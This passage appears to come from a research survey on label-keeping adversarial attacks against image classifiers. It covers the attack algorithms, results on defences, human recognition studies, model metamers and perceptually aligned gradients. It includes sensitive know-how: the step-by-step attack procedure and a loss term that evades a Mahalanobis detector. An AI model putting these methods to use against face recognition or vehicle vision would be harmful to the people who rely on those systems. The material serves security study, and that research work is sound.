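Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack Type I*, changed real images until people gave a different answer but the network didn't. One of their targets was FaceNet, which turns each face into a list of numbers and treats two faces as the same person if their lists are close enough. Tang and colleagues used a generative model to turn men's faces into women's and the reverse. Thirty people judged the results, and 69.8% of the attempts produced a real-looking face of the other sex that FaceNet still accepted as the same person. These images remained recognizable to people, so they are closer to the redrawn digits of Tramèr and colleagues than to an image that dissolves.

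In 2022, Borji proposed altering the image until people could no longer name it, using gradients because they are much faster than evolutionary search. The attack reversed the sign of the step in an ordinary iterative attack. On handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.9 per pixel value, about 75% of the images kept their label after one step and over 99% after five. Borji contrasted the 75% with zero accuracy for people, but hadn't tested any people. The algorithm also set a maximum change to each pixel value but no minimum, so the image could stay close to the original.

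### The algorithm

Borji's 2026 version enforces a minimum L2 distance $m$. Starting from the original photograph $x$, it repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for the original label at the current image.
2. Take a small step against the gradient, which makes the original label more probable.
3. Clip every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Measure the L2 distance from the original. If it is less than $m$, push the image straight outwards until the distance equals $m$.

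If $z$ is the image after step 3, the push gives

$$x' = x + m\,\frac{z-x}{\lVert z-x\rVert_2}.$$

Suppose an image has two pixel values, (0.5, 0.5), and the minimum distance is 0.4. If the first step moves the image to (0.53, 0.46), the perturbation is (0.03, −0.04), with length 0.05. The push makes the perturbation eight times as long and moves the image to (0.74, 0.18).

This first jump may change the model's label for the image, because the gradient describes the loss only near the starting point. Later steps can recover the original label by searching at distance $m$ or beyond until the loss is low again. The push can also move pixel values outside the valid range. Clipping them again makes the image valid but may leave it slightly less than $m$ from the original.

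The versions of the attack differ in how they carry out step 2. The sign version uses the PGD update for an L-infinity budget and the L2 version uses the one for an L2 budget, both in the opposite direction. The momentum versions apply one of these two rules to a running total of gradients, $g^{t+1} = \mu g^t + \nabla_x J / \lVert \nabla_x J \rVert_1$.

The decay factor $\mu$ sets how quickly old gradients fade. At 0.8, a gradient from ten steps ago has about a tenth of the weight of the newest one. At 1.0, all gradients have equal weight, and above 1.0 the oldest have the most.

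Nie and colleagues introduced the L2 and momentum versions without the outward push. These versions rely on many small steps adding up to a large perturbation, so if some steps cancel, the image can end up closer to the original than the attacker wants.

### Success and transfer on undefended networks

Nie and colleagues attacked four networks using 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all four classified correctly. On Inception-v3, nearly every image kept its label when the perturbation size was below 16 levels out of 255. The table shows the share of images that kept their label at size 80, after 250 steps with a decay factor of 0.8.

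| Version | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 80.6% | 90.7% | 87.0% | 63.9% |
| L2 | 64.8% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 43.5% |
| Sign with momentum | 91.7% | 92.6% | 88.9% | 78.1% |
| L2 with momentum | 87.0% | 94.4% | 80.6% | 65.7% |

The near-perfect success at small sizes means little by itself, because the main outlines were still visible at size 16. At size 80, Nie and colleagues judged that nothing useful remained visible after more than 100 attack steps. They judged both cases by eye and didn't test other people.

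Many of the failures at size 80 seem to come from a weak search. With 400 steps, every version reached at least 92% success on Inception-v3. With a decay factor of 1.0, both momentum versions reached 99%. With a factor of 1.4, a gradient from ten steps ago has about 29 times the weight of the newest one, and the L2 momentum version fell to 51%. Borji compared the four versions on CIFAR-10 at the same L2 distance of about 8, and each succeeded on at least 99.5% of images.

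The size of the ImageNet perturbations is also unclear. Nie and colleagues report signal-to-noise ratios of 6.0 to 7.3 decibels between the original and attacked images. The usual formula converts these to a typical change of 110 to 128 levels, which is impossible if no pixel value changed by more than 80. Either the stated size wasn't a strict maximum or they calculated the ratio differently.

The images rarely keep their original label on a network other than the one attacked. In the size-80 tests, no other network gave that label to more than 3.8% of them. Borji found that transfer depends on the dataset. A second network kept the label on about 97% of attacked digits, 36% of CIFAR-10 images and 10% of ImageNet images, and the ImageNet figure fell to zero at larger distances.

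Evolved patterns transferred more often. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, gave the same label to roughly a fifth of the patterns evolved on either one. Two copies of the same ImageNet network, trained from different random starting weights, gave the same label to 64% of evolved patterns.

### What people and a second network recognise

To test whether the images become unrecognisable, Borji attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tried the resulting images on five people and a VGG-11, a network with a different design that Borji trained separately. The people saw each image enlarged, with no time limit, and chose one of the ten classes or "cannot tell".

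For each attacked image, Borji also made a control by adding Gaussian noise to the original photograph, with the same L2 norm as the attack's perturbation. If the attack only destroyed information, this noise should do about as much damage.

| L2 distance | VGG-11, attacked | VGG-11, noise | People, attacked | People, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 93% | 85% | 85% |
| 2.5 | 96.5% | 54% | 88% | 81% |
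| 5 | 80% | 20% | 63% | 50% |
| 8 | 64% | 15% | 37% | 44% |
| 16 | 48.5% | 14.5% | 8% | 5% |

The ResNet-18 gave all of the attacked images their original label, with almost 100% confidence. This is partly because Borji kept only the images on which the attack had succeeded, but the attack succeeded on nearly every image.

The participants' accuracy fell from 88% at a distance of 2.5 to 8% at 16, where they chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time. The 88% is 15 correct answers out of 17 (95% confidence interval 71% to 100%), and the 8% is one out of 12 (0 to 25%). These intervals are far enough apart that the fall is hard to doubt, but the pilot was too small to show much about the shape of the curve in between. Answers from the same person are also not independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

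VGG-11 classified the noisy images much less accurately than the attacked ones. Borji takes this as evidence that the attack doesn't simply destroy information. Part of the perturbation has to keep the label, so it may preserve more information about the original class than random noise does. The noisy images had lower accuracy even though Borji clipped them to the valid range, which made their perturbations slightly smaller than intended.

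The people's answers are inconclusive. People recognised more attacked images than noisy ones at a distance of 5 and fewer at 8, but both differences are well within the uncertainty. VGG-11 is also a poor substitute for a person. At a distance of 5 it recognised 20% of the noisy images, while people recognised 50%. At 16 it recognised almost half of the attacked images, while people recognised hardly any. Its advantage on attacked images may come from features that the two networks share and people can't see.

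### CLIP and the reversal on ImageNet

Borji repeated the comparison with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, which can choose between class names without training on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 at a distance of 8, CLIP recognised 66% of the attacked images and 17% of the noisy ones, so its results agreed with VGG-11's. At the largest distance, CLIP recognised 24% of the attacked images, which was closer to people's 8% than VGG-11's 48.5% was.

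On ImageNet, the order reversed, and at a minimum distance of 100 CLIP recognised 33% of the attacked images and 61% of the noisy ones. A second ordinary network couldn't have shown this, because its accuracy would have been too low to leave much room for a difference. At a minimum distance of only 30, a VGG-16 already recognised just 12.5% of the attacked images and 15.5% of the noisy ones.

Borji thinks that on ImageNet the attack actively destroys the content people would use. Image size probably matters too, because independent noise averages out over the many pixels of a large photograph, whereas the attack's perturbation need not. Either way, the CIFAR-10 result doesn't hold for label-keeping attacks in general. The ImageNet tests used photographs from only ten classes and included no human participants.

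### The loss of texture before edges

Borji also measured whether the attack removes texture or edges first. The texture measure compares how often each pair of grey levels occurs side by side before and after the attack. The edge measure compares the outlines that a standard edge detector finds. Both equal 1 when nothing has changed.

| L2 distance | Texture similarity | Edge overlap |
|---|---|---|
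| 1 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 2.5 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.31 |

The two scales aren't directly comparable. Unrelated edge maps overlap a little by chance, so a score of 0.31 doesn't mean a third of the object's outline survived. The accuracy of a network that Borji trained only on edge maps fell from 60% to 10.5%, about the rate of guessing, so the remaining edges weren't enough to identify the object.

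Borji found that, relative to clean accuracy, a vision transformer did 8 to 11 percentage points worse on the attacked images than a second convolutional network at every distance from 2.5 upwards. Earlier research had found that convolutional networks rely heavily on texture, while people and vision transformers rely more on shape, so the transformer should have done better if surviving edges carried the label. The transformer was small, with 83.2% clean accuracy, and a larger one might behave differently, but there is no sign that a preference for shape closes the gap with people.

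### Why distant images can keep their label

A CIFAR-10 classifier turns 3,072 numbers into ten scores, so near almost any image there are at least 3,062 independent directions in which a tiny change leaves all ten scores practically the same. An attacker who keeps taking small steps in such directions can end up far from the original image.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a network that let them change an image while keeping the output exactly the same. The network retains all information about the image until the end, when it discards everything except the class scores. They combined the scores from one photograph with the discarded numbers from another and ran the network backwards. This produced images that looked like the second photograph but received the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. The network's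 error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, similar to that of ordinary networks of the time. A gradient-based version of the attack gave similar results on a ResNet-152.

They partly blame the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using the rest. Tang and colleagues illustrate the problem with points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, one of radius 0.8 inside another of radius 1. A network that used at most 90 of the 100 coordinates made less than one error in 10,000, because 90 are nearly always enough to tell which sphere a point is on. But an attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by increasing its other ten coordinates, without changing the network's answer.

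Each step of a label-keeping attack lowers the loss, so the attack adds new evidence for the label as well as drifting in directions the network ignores. The black squares of Gupta and colleagues show that this evidence can be enough to produce the label without any photograph underneath. So a network that still answers "cat" after the picture has dissolved isn't necessarily detecting what is left of the original cat.

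### When unrecognisable images cause harm

Whether this is a security problem depends on what an attacker gains from an image that people can't read. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) gives the example of a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition. Nobody is watching, so the thief can present anything. A dissolved image of the owner might work, but so might a mask, and the thief doesn't care whether a person could recognise either.

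The attack in Nie and colleagues' face-recognition example would start from a picture that the system already accepts as an authorised user. Someone who has such a picture could simply present it, so dissolving it helps only if the original would expose the attacker. Nguyen and colleagues had a similar situation in mind when they warned that people near a security camera might not realise what a patch of noise was for.

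A guard, however, would probably find it odd if a visitor held up coloured static. Gilmer and colleagues argue that an attacker at a guarded checkpoint would prefer a good disguise, which could fool both the guard and the camera.

To impersonate someone with the label-keeping attack as Nie and Borji tested it, an attacker would also need the model's gradients and a starting picture. According to *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026), attackers in real applications usually know neither the face-recognition model nor the photograph that the user enrolled. Making the images on a different model is unlikely to help much, since they hardly ever transfer between ImageNet networks.

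The attack is more useful when someone present would step in if they understood what was happening. Gilmer and colleagues describe earlier work on voice commands that sound like noise to people but that devices carry out. A homeowner might react to a television advertisement that said "unlock the door" but might not notice a burst of noise. Even then, the attack works only if the device doesn't confirm the command aloud. Nguyen and colleagues propose a similar case for images, in which a background pattern that visitors ignore causes a search engine to misidentify a web page's topic.

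In Borji's traffic-light example, a driver sees a green light from a distance, and then rain hides it. A careful driver slows down because the light may have changed. If an attacker corrupts the camera image so that a self-driving car stays confident of "green", the car may drive through after the light has turned red.

This would be a serious failure, but an attacker who can rewrite the camera's image could also replace it with a clear picture of a green light. Gilmer and colleagues similarly argue that knocking over a stop sign is easier than altering it subtly. Ordinary rain isn't chosen using the model's gradient, so the attack's success rate doesn't predict how the car would cope with bad weather.

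If nobody gains from the confusion, an image that keeps the model's label after people can no longer recognize it only shows how models differ from people. A CIFAR-10 network that labels static "cat" in a laboratory harms no one. But a network can assign almost full confidence to a picture in which people can't identify anything, and this matters in practice for systems that use confidence to decide whether an image is clear enough to act on.

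The same difference can also have legitimate uses. *Hiding Visual Information via Obfuscating Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) applies the label-keeping objective to face recognition, to hide a picture from people while the recogniser still works. Nie and colleagues suggest using their images for encryption, with a particular network as the key. Each image can carry at most about ten bits if the network outputs only one of 1,000 labels. Anyone who obtains the network can also read those bits.

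## Tests of the defences against label-keeping attacks

Nie and colleagues tested the label-keeping attack only on four networks with ordinary training and no defence, though they call it hard to defend against. Borji compared several defences on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 as the base network. The attacks were white-box and used straight-through gradients for transforms that have no gradient. In the table, label-keeping success is the share of images that kept their label at the largest L2 distance, about 16.

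| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under PGD | Label-keeping success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| JPEG compression, quality 40 | 78% | 11% | 99% |
| Random resizing and padding | 85% | 0% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 74% | 45% | 100% |

Blurring and randomized smoothing didn't stop the attack either. With smoothing, the success rate dipped briefly at small distances and then recovered.

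Borji also defined a model's resistance as one minus the average success of label-keeping attacks against it over all distances. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between resistance and robust accuracy was about −0.02. On MNIST, robust accuracy ranged from 0% to 86%, but resistance was zero for every model. Borji concluded that the two attacks exploit separate weaknesses and that none of these defences helps against label-keeping attacks.

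### Why the defences allow the attack

Adversarial training and the label-keeping attack both lower the loss for the original label, so neither counteracts the other. Training changes the model's weights to lower the loss on images within the perturbation budget, while the attack changes the image to lower the loss beyond the minimum distance.

In the linear example, a classifier with weights (2, −1) gives the image (0.6, 0.4) a margin of 0.8. A label-changing attacker lowers the first value and raises the second. A label-keeping attacker does the opposite and can reach (1.0, 0.0), where the margin is 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.0 = 2.0. No training budget prevents this move, because the objective penalises low margins and this one is high. The altered image's label is also harder to change, requiring an L-infinity perturbation of about 0.67, compared with 0.27 for the original.

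The attacker doesn't need to raise the margin. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a linear classifier's score stays the same when the image moves at right angles to the weights. For example, moving from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.9, 1.0) leaves the margin at 0.8.

Adversarial training can add to this freedom. It may favour weights of (2, 0), which ignore the fragile second pixel and so let the attacker set it to anything. Tang and colleagues describe the same problem using three features. People judge an image by the first and second, while the classifier has learned to use the first and third. A label-changing attacker alters the third feature, which people ignore, and a label-keeping attacker alters the second, which the classifier ignores. Training the classifier to stop using the third feature doesn't make it use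 the second.

A training image near (1.0, 0.0) with a negative label would help. CIFAR-10 has no comparable example for dissolved images, since it contains no pictures of noise and no class for them.

Randomized smoothing goes further, because its usual training rewards a network for keeping the label on images that people can't recognise. In Borji's pilot, people recognised only 5% of photographs covered in Gaussian noise with an L2 norm of 16, which corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 0.29. Cohen and colleagues trained networks at $\sigma = 0.5$ and above, so the networks learned to keep the original label under even heavier noise. The certificate needs this behaviour, but a defence against label-keeping attacks would teach networks not to keep the label on such images.

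Transforms fail for the simpler reason that they change the image the network receives but not how the network labels it. Even without a transform, the ResNet-18 kept the original label for every attacked image. To get past JPEG compression, the attacker needs an image whose compressed version the network labels "cat". Compressing an image a second time at the same quality changes it very little, so a compressed image that the network labels "cat" will usually work as it is, as will any other image that compresses to the same result. Random resizing and padding is harder to get past because the network has to give the same label at many sizes and positions, but the attacker can manage this by averaging gradients over them.

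### Weaknesses of the comparison

A label-keeping attack could succeed 100% of the time even against a perfect classifier, because a photograph of another cat can be far from the original image and still correctly keep the label "cat". The attack exposes a fault only if people can't recognise the result as a cat.

Borji has such evidence for the undefended ResNet-18, since the five participants saw images made against that network. Images made against the defended models may well look different, and the paper reports no human judgements of them. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, used another label-keeping method and found that people recognised its images more often when the target was an adversarially trained network.

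The MNIST result is especially hard to interpret, although Borji presents it as the clearest evidence that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated. A second network still recognised 94% of the attacked digits at the largest distance, compared with 99% of the originals, and Borji takes this to mean that the digits remain broadly recognisable. If people can still read a digit, a model is right to keep its label, so zero resistance to the attack would not be a fault.

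The correlation of −0.02 is weak evidence because it covers at most six models, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.8 to 0.8. Nearly all of these models also had a success rate close to 100%, which left little variation for robust accuracy to explain.

The attack's lower success rate against randomized smoothing at small minimum distances is probably due to a flaw in the search. An image at a distance of 8 also satisfies a minimum of 2, so the best possible success rate cannot increase as the minimum increases. An attack that does worse at small minimums than at large ones has therefore missed images that exist. A plausible reason is that the smoothed network misclassified many of the original photographs, so the attacker had to move some distance from them before most noisy copies received the right label.

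Borji's test of smoothing wasn't a fair one, because it added noise to images for a network that had never trained on noise, and accuracy collapsed even on unattacked images. The paper treats the result as confounded, like the one for blurring. Smoothing as Cohen and colleagues designed it, with a network trained on noise, has not been tested against this attack.

The most useful comparison is therefore between the undefended network and the adversarially trained one. It shows that an attacker can still keep the label at an L2 distance of 16 when the network has a robust accuracy of 45%. But only one adversarially trained network was tested, its robust accuracy is well below the 75% of the best models on the leaderboard, and nobody has checked whether the attack images made for it are unrecognisable.

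### Other tests of adversarially trained networks

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested adversarially trained networks with a different attack, which turns a photograph into a near-copy of another one without losing the first one's label. They start from a source image, such as a goose, and choose a target image, such as a terrier. Each step goes like this:

1. Compute the difference between the target and the current image.
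2. Remove the part of the difference that lies along the gradient of the loss, since moving that way would change the model's confidence.
3. Move 1% of the way along what remains.
4. Take a very small step against the gradient to make up for any confidence lost.

After 300 to 400 steps, the image looks almost exactly like the terrier, but the network still labels it "goose" with high confidence. The table shows how far the final image typically is from the target, in levels out of 255 per pixel value. The last two columns give the network's average confidence in the source label over triangles whose corners are the source image and two of the final images.

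| Network | Distance from target, ordinary training | Distance from target, adversarial training | Confidence, ordinary training | Confidence, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2 | 7 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, ImageNet | 3 | 12 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 28–32 | 0.86 | 0.79–0.89 |

Adversarial training didn't prevent the attack, but it kept the final image several times further from the target, and traces of the source were sometimes visible. This makes sense because a picture of a terrier that the network labels "goose" is also a label-changing attack on the terrier photograph. Adversarial training protects images close to real photographs, including the target. It gives no such protection against a label-keeping attack that ends in static, because static isn't close to any photograph.

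Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude from the triangles that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to large changes. The ResNet-50 results support this, especially since the adversarially trained version was less confident about the source images. The evidence from DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, is less clear, because adversarial training reduced the share of each triangle where confidence stayed within 0.1 of the source image's, from 67% to 43%. The triangles also aren't quite comparable, because the images for adversarially trained networks remain further from their targets.

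Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, provide evidence against the idea that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated. They compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. They then measured how many dimensions the resulting images spread over, using the participation ratio

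$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the images in direction $j$. If the variance is equal in $k$ directions and zero in the rest, $d$ equals $k$.

For an ordinary network, $d$ was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. It fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust networks. For real photographs of one class, $d$ is about 10. The L2 distance from the starting noise to the set also grew, from very small for ordinary networks to about 24 for the sets with the fewest dimensions.

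So greater robustness seems to go with a narrower set of accepted images, which a comparison based only on success rates would miss. An attacker still needs only one suitable image in the set, and 250 dimensions leave plenty of room for one. The 90% threshold may cause part of the narrowing. Salvatore and colleagues note that robust networks typically assign only 60–70% confidence to photographs they classify correctly, so the threshold is much stricter for them.

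### Turning one digit or face into another

In 2018, Tang and colleagues tested other defences with images that change into something else instead of dissolving. Their attack encodes an image as a short list of numbers that a decoder network can turn back into an image. The attacker adjusts these numbers to lower both the loss of the attacker's own classifier for a new class and the loss of the target network for the old class. The second loss has no weight at first, so the image changes freely. Its weight then grows until the target network again predicts the original class. In one example, a 4 became a 5, and the target network still gave "4" a probability of 99.41%.

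The first defence tested was feature squeezing, which is meant to detect images whose label changes easily. It simplifies the image, here by reducing every pixel to black or white and smoothing over 2×2-pixel squares, and rejects the image if the network's predictions change by more than a threshold. The table shows the share of MNIST images the defence rejected, with 500 images of each kind.

| Images | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
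|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 23.4% | 10.2% | 5.0% |
| Label-keeping attack | 30.6% | 12.2% | 7.6% |
| One-step attack | 87.0% | 77.6% | 72.6% |
| DeepFool | 99.8% | 97.4% | 87.2% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 99.8% | 97.6% | 84.2% |

Tang and colleagues report no significant difference between unaltered and label-keeping images. The seven-point gap at the low threshold is probably real with this many images, but it is far too small to be useful. On FaceNet, a face-recognition network, squeezing with a 5×5-pixel filter rejected 97.1% of PGD images, 6.4% of unaltered faces and only 3.2% of label-keeping ones.

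Unlike many label-changing images, the redrawn digits and faces don't sit just across a decision boundary, and they contain no added noise. Squeezing might affect coloured static differently, so these results don't establish how the detector would handle Borji's images.

The next defence tested was adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar scores to an image and its attacked version. Accuracy rose to 98.5% on label-changing images but was only 14.2% on label-keeping images. Pairing is the wrong training for label-changing attacks, because if an attacker has turned a 4 into a 5, the network should give the two images different scores.

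Finally, they retrained FaceNet on attacked faces and tested it on others. The first column shows which attack produced the training images.

| Retrained on | Ordinary faces | Label-keeping | One-step | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-keeping images | 99.0% | 55.4% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| One-step images | 99.5% | 11.0% | 100% | 99.6% |
| PGD images | 99.7% | 14.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

Training on label-changing images left accuracy on label-keeping images at 11% to 14%, while training on label-keeping images raised it to 55.4%. This supports the view that each attack needs its own training data. However, the first row shows a weakness in the test, because a network trained only on label-keeping images was almost perfect against one-step and PGD images. This is probably because all the attacked images came from the original FaceNet, and the label-changing ones stopped working after almost any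 retraining.

None of the retrained networks was tested against a new attack designed for it, so the 55.4% probably overstates robustness. The low figures are more convincing, because even old label-keeping images fooled the retrained networks most of the time.

### Detecting dissolved images

Borji tested several detectors on dissolved images from CIFAR-10. Two of them, which use the network's confidence or a related energy score, flagged none, because the network was almost completely confident in its answers. A third, the Mahalanobis detector, measures how far an image's features inside the network are from those of the training images, relative to how much the training features vary. It flagged every dissolved image at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean images.

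An attacker who knows about this detector can add its distance $d_M$ to the loss and minimise

$$J(x', y) + \lambda\, d_M(x'),$$

while keeping the image beyond the minimum L2 distance. With $\lambda = 0.001$, detection dropped from 100% to zero, and every image still kept its label at an L2 distance of about 12. The same images also evaded a detector fitted to different data, so the attacker doesn't need to know the detector's exact parameters.

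The result was the same on the adversarially trained ResNet-18. When the attacker put much more weight on evading the detector, label-keeping success fell to about 53% on this network and 11% on the ordinary one. But the attacker has no reason to choose such a large weight, because a small one already evades detection completely.

### Training on both kinds of attack

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) trained one small MNIST network against both attacks. For the label-keeping attack, they used 500 digits altered by an algorithm, with correct labels supplied by ten people. They tested the network on 100 digits that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by hand, counting an answer as correct if it matched the label people gave. They also tested it against PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.3.

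| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy on hand-altered digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 80.0% |
| PGD images | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| PGD images, then altered digits | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both together | 79.0% | 71.0% |

PGD training made the network worse on the altered digits, which agrees with what Tramèr and colleagues found. Training on both kinds together recovered 13 points, more than half of the lost accuracy, but lowered accuracy under PGD by about ten points. The test used only 100 digits, so the 13-point recovery is about twice its standard error. No version did better on the altered digits than the network with ordinary training.

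The human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues used labels assigned by the algorithm instead, accuracy on the hand-altered digits fell below 30%. Extending this method to dissolved images would be harder, because the network would need an extra class or a way to give no answer, and the extra class that Nguyen and colleagues tried didn't help on MNIST.

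## Which unrecognisable images a defended model still accepts

Nobody has shown people the images that Borji's attack produces against a defended network. The closest evidence comes from model metamers, which are images adjusted from noise until they produce nearly the same activity inside a network as a photograph does. Researchers have made metamers for dozens of networks, with and without adversarial training, and asked people what the images show.

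### Making a model metamer

In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to people because they produce the same response in the visual system. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied the idea to networks. Their method goes like this:

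1. Run a photograph through the network and record the activations $a$, the numbers that the network computes at a chosen stage.
2. Start a new image from white noise and compute its activations $a'$ at the same stage.
3. Change the new image's pixels slightly, following the gradient, to reduce the relative difference $\lVert a'-a\rVert / \lVert a\rVert$.
4. Repeat step 3 until the activations match.

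The network computes each stage from the one before, so if two images produce matching activations at one stage, their activations also match at every later stage and they receive the same label. Feather and colleagues counted a metamer as successful only if it received the photograph's label and its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than those of two random images match each other.

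A label-keeping attacker has an easier task than the metamer search, because only the label has to match. But nothing in the metamer search pushes the image away from the photograph or makes it hard to recognise. Any remaining difference between the two images is one that the network has discarded by the chosen stage.

### What people recognise in metamers

Feather and colleagues made metamers for five standard ImageNet networks and asked 22 people to sort them into 16 categories. Metamers matched at an early stage closely resemble the photograph. For those matched at the last stages, people did little better than chance (about 6%), and many of the images look like noise. The networks still labelled these metamers as accurately as they labelled the photographs.

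Networks trained on larger datasets or without labels gave similar results. Training on images with altered textures, which makes a network rely more on shape, didn't help either. Similarly, Borji found that a vision transformer was no better than a second convolutional network at recognising dissolved images.

Feather and colleagues tested five adversarially trained networks with different architectures and perturbation budgets. People recognised the metamers of all five significantly more often than those of ordinary networks, but late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs. The participants chose from 16 categories, which makes recognition look better than it is, since people can score above chance on badly distorted images.

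Training on random perturbations of the same size had no comparable benefit. Randomized smoothing trains networks on much heavier noise, so this result doesn't test it. Feather and colleagues also tried penalising fine noise while making metamers for an ordinary network. This made the metamers easier to recognise, but they were still harder to recognise than those from an adversarially trained network, so adversarial training must do more than make the images smoother.

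### Robust accuracy is a poor guide to recognisability

Across 26 networks of all kinds, robustness and the recognisability of final-stage metamers had a correlation of 0.73. Most of this came from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. With so few networks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. Among adversarially trained networks, the two may be modestly related, but a network's rank on a robustness leaderboard is a poor guide to whether people could recognise the images it accepts.

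Two modified versions of AlexNet support this. One has built-in low-pass filters, which blur its internal images before the network shrinks them. Many networks shrink an image by keeping every second value, which turns the row 0, 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, the same result as for a row of zeros, so later stages respond to stripes and to a blank area in the same way. If the network first averages neighbouring values with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the striped row becomes 0.5 throughout and still differs from the row of zeros after shrinking.

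The other version starts with filters modelled on the primate visual cortex and adds noise during training. The two versions were about equally robust, and both were more robust than the ordinary AlexNet, but people recognised far more metamers from the version with low-pass filters. The gain was mostly at intermediate stages, with little at the final stage. A label-keeping attacker only has to control the final output, so low-pass filtering alone probably wouldn't prevent the attack.

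### Matching several networks at once

Other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers made for an ordinary ResNet-50, but did better on those made for adversarially trained versions. How often they recognised a set of metamers correlated closely with how often people did. Feather and colleagues conclude that the unrecognisable images depend on peculiarities of single networks, and that adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities.

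Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, reasoned that an image matched to several networks cannot depend on the peculiarities of one. They matched activations about 80% of the way through each network, switching between three or four networks every ten steps for 40,000 steps. Metamers for single networks were unrecognisable at this depth, but those for a group of ordinary convolutional networks and for a group of robust networks were recognisable.

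Vision transformers behaved differently. Images from a group of ordinary transformers were neither natural-looking nor recognisable, while those from a robust group looked natural but had low recognition scores. However, the scores came from other classifiers rather than people, and a second classifier was a poor substitute for people on Borji's images.

A defender could try to use this result by accepting a label only when several networks assign it. The attacker would then need an image that gets the same label from all of them. This is much easier than matching thousands of activations, as the ensemble metamers do, so the attacker's images might not have to be as recognisable as those metamers.

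### Why the gradients of robust models look like objects

Label-keeping attacks follow the gradient of the loss. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) displayed this gradient as a picture with one value per pixel. It looks like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained ones it follows edges and other visible features of the object.

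Changing an image to raise an ordinary network's score for a class usually produces a grainy version of the original. In 2019, Santurkar and colleagues found that the same procedure on an adversarially trained network produces pictures that resemble the class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the effect under randomized smoothing too. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports it even in only slightly robust networks, trained with small perturbation budgets that leave clean accuracy almost unchanged.

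The linear example shows how this can happen. The gradient of a linear classifier's score is its weights, so when adversarial training changes the weights from (2, −1) to (2, 0), the fragile second pixel disappears from the gradient and only the informative first pixel remains.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give a more general explanation. Realistic images fill only a small part of the space of possible images, known as the data manifold. From any photograph, some directions lead to other realistic images and the rest lead off the manifold. For a very small perturbation $u$, the network's output changes by

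$$f(x+u) - f(x) \approx \nabla f(x)\cdot u.$$

If the output hardly changes for any $u$ that leads off the manifold, the gradient has almost no component in those directions. It therefore lies almost entirely along the directions in which realistic images vary, so it looks like part of a realistic image. Srinivas and colleagues prove that these two properties are equivalent in the limit of very small noise.

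They also suggest why training for robustness has this effect, using a method that penalises the squared length of the gradient. The penalty splits into two parts:

$$\lambda\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2 = \lambda\lVert\nabla_{\text{on}} f\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\nabla_{\text{off}} f\rVert^2.$$

The network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to distinguish a cat from a dog. Classifying the training images doesn't require sensitivity in other directions, so the network can reduce it without losing accuracy.

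Measurements on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 fit this account. As Srinivas and colleagues strengthened the robustness training, the networks' sensitivity to noise off the manifold fell, while their sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. With still stronger training, both fell and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most realistic at an intermediate strength, judged by their similarity to a diffusion model's output. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training must work this way.

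In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested the link in reverse by training networks directly to have object-like gradients. The networks became more robust.

### What object-like gradients mean for label-keeping attacks

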